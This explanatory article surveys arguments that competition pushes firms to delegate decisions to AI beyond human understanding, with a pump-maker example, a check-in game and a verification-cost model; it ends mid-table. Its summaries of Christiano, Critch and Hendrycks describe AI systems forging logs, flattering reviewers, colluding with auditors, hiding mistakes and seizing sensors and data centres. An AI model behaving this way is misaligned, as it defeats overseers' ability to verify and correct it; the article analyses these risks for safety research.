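# Economic pressure to delegate decisions to AI, and the loss of human understanding of what AI systems do

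## What it means to delegate a decision and to understand it

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise human decision-makers, and increasingly let AI systems make decisions themselves. Delegation means letting an AI system choose and carry out an action without a person deciding that case. Delegation is often cheaper and faster than having people decide. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, argue that it also carries a risk that no single organisation controls. When some firms delegate, their rivals face pressure to do the same, and delegation may continue past the point where people can follow, check or correct what the systems do.

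The argument is that organisations gain by delegating decisions to AI, so they delegate more. As a result, more AI systems act, and they act faster than people would, so people understand less of what is done on their behalf.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Suppose a firm makes pumps and buys steel, seals, motors and packaging from a few hundred suppliers. If it hands purchasing to an AI system, it may gain nothing, because checking the system's orders and fixing its mistakes costs more than the human buyers did. It may stand to gain but still not delegate, because one wrong order could stop the factory. It may delegate every order without buying more often or faster, since a factory needs only so much steel. Or it may make far more purchases than before without its managers understanding them any less, perhaps because they understood little to begin with, as when the head of a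 fifty-person purchasing department never knew why each order went to one supplier and not another.

Competitive pressure acts mainly on the second link. This is the loss of customers, capital or position that an organisation expects if its rivals adopt a practice and it does not. A pump maker without rivals could weigh the savings from delegation against the risks and delegate only as much as it liked. If it had rivals that had already cut their costs this way, it might delegate more than it thought wise, even though it would have preferred that no one start delegating.

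### From advice to full delegation

The pump maker could hand over its purchasing in steps. At first, the software compares quotes and recommends a supplier, but a human buyer decides what to order and places the order. Then the firm brings in an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, code or payments. The agent picks the supplier and prepares an order, including the quantity and price, for the buyer to approve. This arrangement has a "human in the loop" because the action waits for a person's approval. Later, the firm has the buyer review only exceptions, such as orders above €10,000 or from a new supplier, and the agent places the rest on its own. Finally, the firm drops these exceptions and the agent places every order, while the buyer, if the firm still employs one, looks at a monthly total.

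How much a firm has delegated to its purchasing software becomes clear when the buyer is off sick for a week. If the software only advises, or if every order needs approval, the firm buys nothing. With approval by exception, routine orders go out and the unusual ones pile up. With full delegation, purchasing carries on as normal.

Strictly speaking, delegation begins with approval by exception, when the buyer stops choosing orders and instead chooses the rule that decides which orders a person reviews. That rule flags only the kinds of cases its author thought of. For example, if the agent splits a €16,000 purchase into two €8,000 deliveries for sound storage reasons, both fall below the review threshold and no person sees either one.

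People can also delegate decisions in practice while the rules still require their approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on decades of research into automation, describes "approval fatigue", in which people whom an agent repeatedly asks for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. A buyer who approves 300 orders a day with little attention has in effect delegated those decisions to the agent.

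Engineers have long graded arrangements like these. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation that regulators use for cars are a later example. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their "approver" matches approval by exception, since the agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations, and their "observer" matches full delegation. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on this scale, however capable it is. Their main point is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately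 from capability. If they are right, better AI does not by itself move the pump maker from one step to the next; somebody has to choose the move, so the incentives behind that choice matter.

In their framework, the user can be an AI agent. The pump maker's orders could therefore all wait for approval without any human being involved, because a second agent could approve them.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), defines delegation more broadly, to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. This definition raises the question of who answers for a bad order, which the narrower one leaves open. The question gets harder in a delegation chain, where one agent passes parts of its task to others, which may pass them on again. For example, the purchasing agent might ask a freight agent to arrange transport, and the freight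 agent might ask a third agent to book the lorry. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when each agent in a chain carries out any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain unchecked.

### Comprehension, verification and audit

A person understands a system's decision if they know what the system did, why it did it, and what would have changed its choice. For example, a buyer understands an AI agent's order for steel if she knows that the agent chose a Polish mill over a Spanish one because the Polish mill could deliver sooner, and that it would have chosen the Spanish mill if the warehouse had held another two weeks' stock.

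Verification means confirming that a result is right or acceptable, whether or not anyone understands how the system reached it. An airline passenger can verify that the flight has arrived in Lisbon without understanding the autopilot. Likewise, the buyer can weigh the steel, test its grade and compare the invoice with the quote.

The passenger can easily recognise Lisbon, though, and engineers somewhere understand the autopilot. The buyer can easily verify that the right steel arrived, but to verify that the agent got the best deal available, she would have to look into the suppliers it turned down. Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of verification as a property of the task. Mathematical proofs and formally checked code are easy to verify, so a delegator needs little trust in whoever produced them. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so a delegator must either trust the agent or take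 on laborious oversight. They list reversibility as a separate property, and it determines when the delegator has to verify. If the mill takes returns, the firm can inspect the steel after delivery. A motor built to the firm's own design can't be returned, so the firm must verify that order before the agent sends it.

Auditing a system means using records to reconstruct and judge its actions afterwards. If seals from one batch start to fail in customers' pumps, the firm will want to know which orders brought them in, what information the agent had at the time and who set its limits. Good records can answer all three questions. But they may show that the agent bought 4,000 seals from a supplier whose safety certificate had lapsed without showing why it chose that supplier. An audit also comes too late to stop the purchase, although it can prevent the next one.

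Understanding a decision doesn't guarantee that it has been verified, either. The buyer may know exactly why the agent picked a supplier and never discover that the supplier's certificate is forged. The four-link argument ends in a loss of comprehension, and how much harm follows depends on how far verification and audit can replace it. Much of the disagreement about delegation is over how far they can.

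### Why people lose track

One obstacle to understanding an agent's decision is that the AI model inside it is opaque. The way it chooses a steel mill comes from training, which adjusted an enormous number of numerical values, rather than from rules its developers wrote. Nobody can simply read the reason for a choice off those values. Asking the agent to explain itself may not help because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including written reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions.

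There can be too many actions for a person to review, even when each one is clear. At 2,000 orders a day, spending one minute reading each order would take about 33 hours, or roughly a full working day for four people. The orders are also only the end product. Mitchell and colleagues note that to follow an agent's work, an overseer would have to read its reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them and its exchanges with other components, all of which appear faster than a person can review them. Management researchers already had a term for the underlying limit, "span of control", meaning the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

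Reviewers also need expertise. A reviewer who does not know why a pump for seawater needs a different alloy will understand little about an order for one, even with a clear explanation, plenty of time and no other orders to review.

These obstacles call for different remedies, and economic pressure contributes to each differently. More reviewers or a slower agent would deal with volume, and a metallurgist could judge the alloy, but none of these would make the model's workings less opaque. The four-link argument explains volume best, because volume grows directly with delegation. Opacity does not depend on delegation, since it already affects a buyer who only takes the software's advice. Lack of expertise depends partly on delegation, because a firm that no longer pays people to buy steel may eventually employ nobody who knows steel.

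### What AI agents can do now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's abilities by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Because a model fails half the time on tasks of this length, an organisation that relies on it for them still has to find out which results are good.

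The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour working week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

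Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for use in its own research, and its staff found none of the results good enough. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

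Data from inside AI companies point the same way. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts those actual horizons at about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. They are not directly comparable with METR's time horizons, which require success only half the time, but they suggest that long horizons on tidy, checkable tasks are a rather weak guide to performance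 on messy ones.

More capable AI systems are not always given more decisions to make. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The pump maker, by contrast, could fully delegate its packaging orders to a program far weaker than any of these models, because reordering boxes is easy and a mistake costs little.

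### Four views of where delegation leads

Some writers hold that competition drives organisations to delegate more than their people understand, because an organisation that waits for its people to understand loses ground to rivals that do not wait. Economists have formalised a related view, in which checking becomes the scarce resource because the "measurability gap" widens between the tasks AI can do cheaply and those people can afford to verify. Others reply that businesses have their own reasons to keep people in charge, since a business has to pay for its agents' mistakes and explain them to customers. Still others accept that people will not be able to follow everything and look to AI systems to check what people cannot.

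## The view that competition pushes delegation past human understanding

The argument that competition will carry delegation too far developed mainly in essays and online discussions among AI safety researchers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected AI systems to become very good at reaching any goal that people can measure, while people gradually lost the ability to steer society towards anything else. He offered this slower failure as a replacement for the popular picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

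### Judging AI systems by their results

In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't be done by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. It requires understanding what kind of society Bob wants and whether Alice would help create it. Similarly, trial and error is better suited to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of task, because it can test an enormous number of strategies against a measured goal but helps much less with goals that nobody can measure.

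Organisations therefore give AI systems proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what they want. The pump maker might tell its purchasing agent to minimise costs and customer returns within 90 days, and the agent might choose cheap seals that fail on day 100. Once the firm notices, it can count returns over two years instead. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for some time. But as the economy grows more complex, he expects that people will find the repairs too hard to work out. They will hand that job to AI systems too, and will again have to judge those systems by measured results. He imagines companies that profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces that keep complaints down by hiding their own failures.

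On this view, competition makes delegation hard to stop, because a state that slowed it would fall behind economically and militarily. It would also be hard to argue for slowing down, because people would be getting richer for a while and informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

The essay's second half adds that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would do well in training because good performance helps them gain influence, and people could root them out only while people understood more than the systems did. Christiano's argument applies only if alignment fails, meaning that AI systems do not adequately pursue what their developers or users want.

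In 2021 he turned the argument into a story in which AI systems start to run factories, warehouses and building sites, and to design the robots that work in them. At first people can follow what is happening. Then the designes become too complicated for anyone to explain why one is better than another, so people judge them by results: the company pays its shareholders, the products sell, and American cities survive the simulated wars. Some systems cheat, such as a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising any fraud that comes to light later, installing more sensors and auditing the auditors, and this works for a long time.

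By then human chief executives can discuss their own companies only because AI assistants give them talking points. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI forecasts are good enough to show this. Governments adopt new safeguards only if these do not make their countries less competitive. Eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking an AI system. The story ends when the AI systems, which were rewarded in training when no trouble was reported, seize the sensors and the data centres so that no trouble can ever be reported.

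Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. He thought alignment would probably be easier than in the story, society would handle AI less competently, and the outcome would be less bad. The story is useful mainly because the people in it are careful. They fix every problem they find but still lose control, because each fix relies on measurements and they understand less and less of what produces those measurements.

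In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) said that the less people understand a decision, the more they have to train AI systems on how decisions turn out, because they cannot judge the reasoning. He also said that once people can no longer spot bad behaviour themselves, AI systems have to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems.

He did not think either development was bad in itself. He said he could not explain how an Amazon warehouse works, and that most people already live among systems they don't understand, trusting that somebody does. In the future he described, AI systems would often be the ones that understand. Even his optimistic futures include a point at which AI systems acting together could take control, but in those futures they don't want to.

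The danger comes from training AI systems on measured outcomes, because a system can raise its score either by doing the work well or by corrupting the measurement. Christiano described how a coding system could corrupt it by flattering the person who reviews its code, writing code that breaks the reviewer's tests, forging the error logs, or taking over the server so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme case, if AI systems jointly disempowered humanity, nobody could go back and lower their scores.

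People would catch and penalise many of the smaller offences. This might teach a system to stop cheating, or to cheat only where nobody will notice, and Christiano said he did not know which lesson training would produce. He thought that if the problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance. The talk therefore supports the claim that if competition leads people to hand over decisions they can't follow, their safety depends on whether the systems have learned to stop cheating or to cheat only where nobody will notice.

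### Why firms would give up oversight

Christiano says little about why an individual firm would hand over its decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe four incentives to do so, the most direct of which is competitive pressure. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, and they think a company that insisted on strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might even fail.

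AI systems are also easier to scale than human workers. A human buyer needs years of training, and the pump maker cannot copy her. But the company can run a second copy of its purchasing agent at any hour and in any country for the price of the computing, so investors prefer firms that can grow this way. Gaps in governance add to the advantage, because employing a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems faced few equivalent costs when the paper appeared.

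The last incentive is to stop investing in human skill before the AI is ready. If the pump maker expects an agent to take over purchasing in three years, it has little reason to train a new buyer now, and a young person has little reason to learn the trade. After three years, the firm may have to use the agent even if it works poorly, because few trained buyers are left to hire.

Only competitive pressure needs rivals. The other three incentives would apply even to a pump maker that had none.

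Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence as well as understanding. In their view, economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages have made up around 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so companies have had to attract both workers and customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers. They compare a future state that lives off AI profits to today's oil-rich "rentier" states, which rely less on taxing their citizens and are less accountable to them. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but with less and less effect. They might remain wealthy in absolute terms for some time as their share of economic influence shrank.

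They also explain why simple remedies might fail. Requiring human oversight loses some of the value AI could produce, and the greater the loss, the more firms gain by evading the rule. If only some countries adopt the rule, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

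The evidence that competition will push delegation past human understanding is thin. Kulveit and colleagues give no figures for how much strict oversight costs a company. They claim that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and cite Christiano's 2019 essay, which is itself a scenario. The incentives they list make heavy delegation plausible, but the paper does not show how far a company would go before the risks to it outweighed the gains.

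### Slow people and fast economies

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend the argument from firms to whole economies. P(doom) is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. They argue that once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, each firm has reason to use it to cut costs and win customers. A firm may want its staff to keep some decisions, but rivals that accept no such limit can force it to delegate those too. Across the economy, people would hold back growth because they decide orders of magnitude more slowly than machines, and the prospect of faster growth would tempt somebody to remove them from decision-making.

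The temptation to remove people from decisions grows as AI improves, because they account for more of the remaining delay. Suppose the pump maker takes ten hours to approve a new part, with nine hours of engineering work and one hour for a manager to read the results and decide. If AI makes the engineering a thousand times faster, it takes about half a minute, and the manager's share of the delay rises from 10 percent to more than 99 percent. The process is then only about ten times faster than before, and better AI will hardly improve it further. Removing the manager would cut the approval time from about an hour to half a minute.

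But the hour matters only if a faster decision is worth something. A trading firm might lose every deal to a quicker rival, while a factory that introduces four new parts a year would lose very little from the delay. Growiec and Prettner make the bottleneck argument in words. They use their formal model instead to work out how much a society should pay to reduce the risk of extinction, and they conclude that it should pay a great deal even if the risk is low. That result doesn't depend on whether their account of competition is right, so it can't confirm that account.

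They also expect any such transfer of decisions to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

### Selection among AI systems

Competition may also shape which AI systems firms end up with. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution by natural selection needs only three conditions, none of them biological: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

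In his scenario, people check the work of AI systems carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They then give the systems vaguer tasks, such as running a marketing campaign based on past successes, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some firms also loosen the rules. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse.

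A small advantage, if it lasts, is enough to make one kind of AI agent dominant. If half of all AI purchasing agents follow strict rules and half follow loose ones, and firms copy the loose ones 10 percent more often in each round of upgrades, about 91 percent of agents will follow loose rules after 24 rounds. No firm has to intend this, and every firm may think it is just buying the agent with the better record.

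Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models picked up arithmetic and coding from text without anyone planning it. Each step improved performance but left people with less insight into how the system worked. Developers did give up understanding for performance in this case, but the example concerns how they build AI, and a firm can use an opaque system while still checking what it does.

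The three conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks lists being useful to the user as one trait that helps an AI system spread, and merely appearing useful as another. Selection will favour honesty if the pump maker can tell an honest agent from one that hides its mistakes, but may favour concealment if it can't. The outcome therefore depends on how well and how cheaply buyers can check, which is the subject of the economic model in the next section. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends.

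### The production web

The researcher Andrew Critch centred his argument on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "multipolar" world has several powerful AI-enabled actors instead of one. Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives even if people at the front and back change places, or someone wanders off and catches up.

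His main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that hold back begin to fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and start to trade mainly with one another. Together they eventually cover mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, forming a "production web" that can run without outside input. They replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people many cheap goods.

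People lose control of the web through several ordinary failures. The companies abandon banks for faster digital currencies, which leaves auditors without records to trace. Regulators can't work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply. Competition law doesn't help because it is based on harm to consumers, who are doing very well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too heavily to stop it, and it uses up resources they need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

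Critch then changes the details. In one variant, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks adapt by automating themselves, and governments do demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones either loosen their rules or become less important. Each variant ends the same way because the pressure to produce faster remains. Critch likens this pressure to a control loop that keeps rewarding faster production and removing slower producers, including people, whichever job or institution is automated first.

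He tells two similar stories about war. In both, two countries each build a system to detect an attack by the other. In one, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers must give the order, but they have standing instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. A false alarm destroys everyone in both stories. The officers are formally in the loop, but they cannot find out whether the alarm is true.

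These variations show that the story does not depend on one particular sequence of events. But Critch wrote all of them and assumed strong competitive pressure in each, so they don't establish that the process is as robust as he thinks.

### Why a board would drop its check-ins

In the discussion below the essay, Critch described how a single company's board might stop supervising an AI chief executive. At first the board meets the AI regularly to correct its course. Later it decides that these meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop delegating this way, but they never reach an agreement.

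The situation has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. Suppose the pump maker and one rival each have an AI chief executive, and each board can keep its check-ins or drop them. The numbers below are illustrative, and each stands for everything a board cares about, including profit and how closely the company follows the board's wishes.

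| | Rival keeps check-ins | Rival drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Pump maker keeps check-ins** | Pump maker 10, rival 10 | Pump maker 4, rival 12 |
| **Pump maker drops check-ins** | Pump maker 12, rival 4 | Pump maker 6, rival 6 |

If the rival keeps its check-ins, the pump maker gets 10 by keeping its own and 12 by dropping them, because dropping them lets it react faster and take the rival's customers. If the rival drops its check-ins, the pump maker gets 4 by keeping its own and 6 by dropping them, because it stops losing customers. Dropping them is therefore better by 2 whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their check-ins. Each gets 6 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had kept them, because neither is faster than the other and neither board has much control.

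Better information would not help, because both boards can understand the table perfectly and still end up in the bottom right corner. A promise between them would not be enough either, because each would gain by breaking it.

Repeated play can change the result. If the pump maker drops its check-ins and the rival responds by dropping its own for good, the pump maker gains 2 once and then loses 4 in every later round. It loses more than it gains unless it values each round at less than a third of the one before. But the threat works only if the rival can see that the check-ins have stopped, and a company can easily hide this by holding a monthly meeting that checks nothing. With 50 competitors instead of one, it is also harder to tell who has cheated and to punish only them.

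### Would an aligned chief executive warn the board?

Christiano challenged the essay in a long exchange with Critch, asking what an aligned AI chief executive would be doing while its company stopped benefiting people. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce efficiently, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI systems should work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. He asked why such a chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading and ask for help in avoiding it.

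Critch answered that the board would already have told the chief executive to consult less often and go faster. In following those instructions, the chief executive makes many trade-offs that the board regrets, but the board would regret falling behind more. Critch attributed the problem to the boards' failure to bargain with one another, and noted that antitrust law makes such bargaining harder.

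Christiano considered this system a standard example of misalignment, because the AI keeps its board happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the board really wants. If the board has to check every day to stop the AI from doing something disastrous, researchers have not solved the problem they set out to solve.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it dangerous to round "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, so tiny departures could add up over a long series of decisions. The calculation assumes that the departures compound and that nothing corrects them. Christiano was willing to speak of degrees, but replied that the systems in the story are very far from aligned, because they could do something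 much better for their owners, know this, and don't care.

In the game, both firms lose 4 when they both drop their check-ins. For Christiano, that loss measures how badly the AI systems behave when nobody is watching. If the systems were well aligned, both boards could skip the meetings and still have about 10, or a little more because of the time saved. Critch agrees that better alignment would help, but he doubts that companies would wait for it. He expects them to deploy a system once it is reliable enough to improve their own position, which may be well before it is reliable enough for a world where everyone has deployed one.

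Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano might be imagining different check-ins. If a small team can bring the chief executive back into line in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, as Critch describes, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano is right to call it badly misaligned.

### What it costs to look after people

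They also disagreed about how large a handicap human values would be. Christiano thought it would be very small. He imagined an economy in which the average participant reinvests 99 percent of its income, while one participant reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on things such as human welfare. He estimated that this participant's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of such an economy, and taxes already move far more than that from high savers to low savers.

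Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he worried about the early period, when actors that ignore human values might pull ahead before anyone responded. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group comes to care about efficient business above all else. Its fully automated companies make that culture richer and stronger. The other culture feels threatened and allows a similar group to grow. No single change is large enough to make the leaders of the two cultures meet and stop the process.

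Christiano asked why this group would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the long term and build fast companies. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would be to copy the group or invest in it, which would spread its way of working. He added that systems with simple goals, such as maximising production, may find it easier to cooperate than systems with complicated human goals. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that an American widget maker that gave its methods away to Chinese widget makers would lose out to one that sold them, so he could not see why production-minded companies would cooperate any better than the countries they belonged to. The exchange ended without an example that satisfied him.

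The check-in game explains how competition could reward a company for being faster, but not why it would reward a company for abandoning its shareholders or the human race. This gap is the weakest point in Critch's case. Misaligned AI would fill it, but then Christiano's diagnosis is correct.

A third participant doubted that governments would let the process continue. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. The participant argued that these powers already regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction, and are few enough to negotiate with each other. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, they would have the motive and the means to act. One reply was that leaders might trust an AI system's military judgement because it had performed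 well in other fields, and find out too late that it was poor at forecasting wars.

Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such a gradual surrender of control would lead to extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single AI system. By 2024 he had become much more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. These estimates are personal judgements and are not derived from a model or data set.

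### Where to put the effort

The two positions lead to different research priorities. Christiano favours work on making an individual AI system do what its user wants, because he thinks this would remove most of the danger. He also values better coordination, but doubts that the technical work Critch recommends, such as research on how groups of AI systems learn together, would contribute much to it. Critch expects technology companies to pay for alignment anyway, since they want their products to follow instructions. He therefore thinks an additional researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries with powerful AI could bargain and govern one another. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

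In the essay, Critch calls the two kinds of work complementary and arguably both necessary. The dispute is mostly about which kind additional researchers should work on.

The debate resumed after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. A published response, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that competition could make misaligned AI harder to handle and that power might become extremely concentrated. It finds it much less convincing that everyone, including the few people in charge, would lose power if the AI systems were aligned. It asks for a concrete comparison between the pressure to compete viciously and people's selfish reasons not to lose control completely. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI would not be enough, because companies and states would direct much of it, and those institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did exactly as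 it was told.

Nobody in this debate has measured the competitive pressure to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to start, such as tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. Those figures would show how far delegation had gone. To learn whether competition caused it, a researcher would also need to know what happened to similar firms that kept people in charge.

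The result of the check-in game depends on a gain of 2 from dropping the meetings. That figure would have to include the pump maker's own losses from mistakes a meeting would have caught, such as a €3 million order for the wrong alloy. If those losses were more than 2, whether from wasted steel or a law that made the firm pay for harm to others, the pump maker would do better to keep its check-ins even after its rival had dropped them.

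## The view that checking, not intelligence, becomes the scarce resource

Whether the pump maker should drop its check-ins depends on what a check costs and how much harm it prevents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around the cost of checking. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The three business-school researchers argue that such work has value only if somebody can establish that it is right, and that people's capacity to do so will grow much more slowly than AI's capacity to produce. Many other economic models assume that the economy gains the full value of this work once it becomes cheap.

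They think this explains which AI products caught on first. People can judge a chatbot's answer, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, so checking took almost no effort compared with how useful the product was. Longer and riskier tasks are harder to check.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

For each task, written i, the model compares the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost to automate is:

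c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H_i is the task's entropy, a stand-in for how much somebody would have to measure to do the task well. It is low for reordering boxes and high for deciding where to build a factory. K_C is computing power. A is public knowledge, such as published research, and K_IP is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of past orders. Doubling either computing power or total knowledge halves the cost of automating every task.

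The cost to verify is:

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the expert's wage and S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience. The feedback time, t_fb, is how long it takes for the outcome to show whether the work was right. A fault in a computer program can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to show. Long feedback times are expensive even when the check is quick. An engineer might need only an hour to inspect a seal, but if such seals tend to fail after three years, whoever approves it is responsible for it for three years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a choice will turn out without waiting.

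On this view, the cost to automate keeps falling because companies can buy more computing power and knowledge accumulates in databases. Checking depends on human experience, which builds up slowly, in one person at a time.

### Four zones of work

In the model, a task is worth automating if c_A is below the wage, w. It is affordable for people to verify if c_H is below the checking budget, B, which is the most a firm will pay to verify the result. Agent measurability, m_A, is the share of all tasks that AI can do for less than the wage, and human measurability, m_H, is the share that people can verify within the budget. The measurability gap, Δm, is m_A minus m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that are worth automating and affordable to verify.

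Economists used to distinguish routine work, which machines could do, from non-routine work, which they could not. Catalini and colleagues think that what AI will take over depends mainly on whether anyone can measure the results. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini lists legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage among the exposed tasks, though they have traditionally required elite credentials.

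The two thresholds divide work into four zones. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall in the "safe industrial zone" if they are affordable to verify and in the "runaway risk zone" if they are not. People keep the tasks that are expensive to automate, which fall in the "human artisan zone" if they are affordable to verify and in the "pure tacit zone" if they are not.

### A worked example

Suppose the pump maker's work consists of five equal tasks. In arbitrary units, the wage and the checking budget are both 100, and the experts' experience is 10. The table also shows what happens if computing power times knowledge quadruples, and if experience then falls to 6 while the wage stays the same.

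| Task | Cost to automate at first | Cost to automate after AI improves | Feedback time | Cost to verify, experience 10 | Cost to verify, experience 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering boxes | 40 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 33 |
| Buying steel | 80 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 83 |
| Choosing seals | 120 | 30 | 8 | 80 | 133 |
| Designing a pump | 200 | 50 | 15 | 150 | 250 |
| Planning a factory | 400 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 500 |

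At first, AI can do two of the five tasks for less than the wage, and people can afford to verify three. The firm automates boxes and steel and can check both. People still choose the seals, because that task costs 120 to automate.

When AI improves, it can do four tasks for less than the wage of 100. Running the factory isn't one of them, because AI would cost exactly 100 there. Choosing seals moves into the safe zone, which is a gain. But AI can now also design pumps, and checking a design costs 150, more than the firm is willing to pay. The loss of experience then makes the seals too expensive to check as well.

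| | m_A | m_H | Measurability gap | Verifiable share | Share in the risk zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
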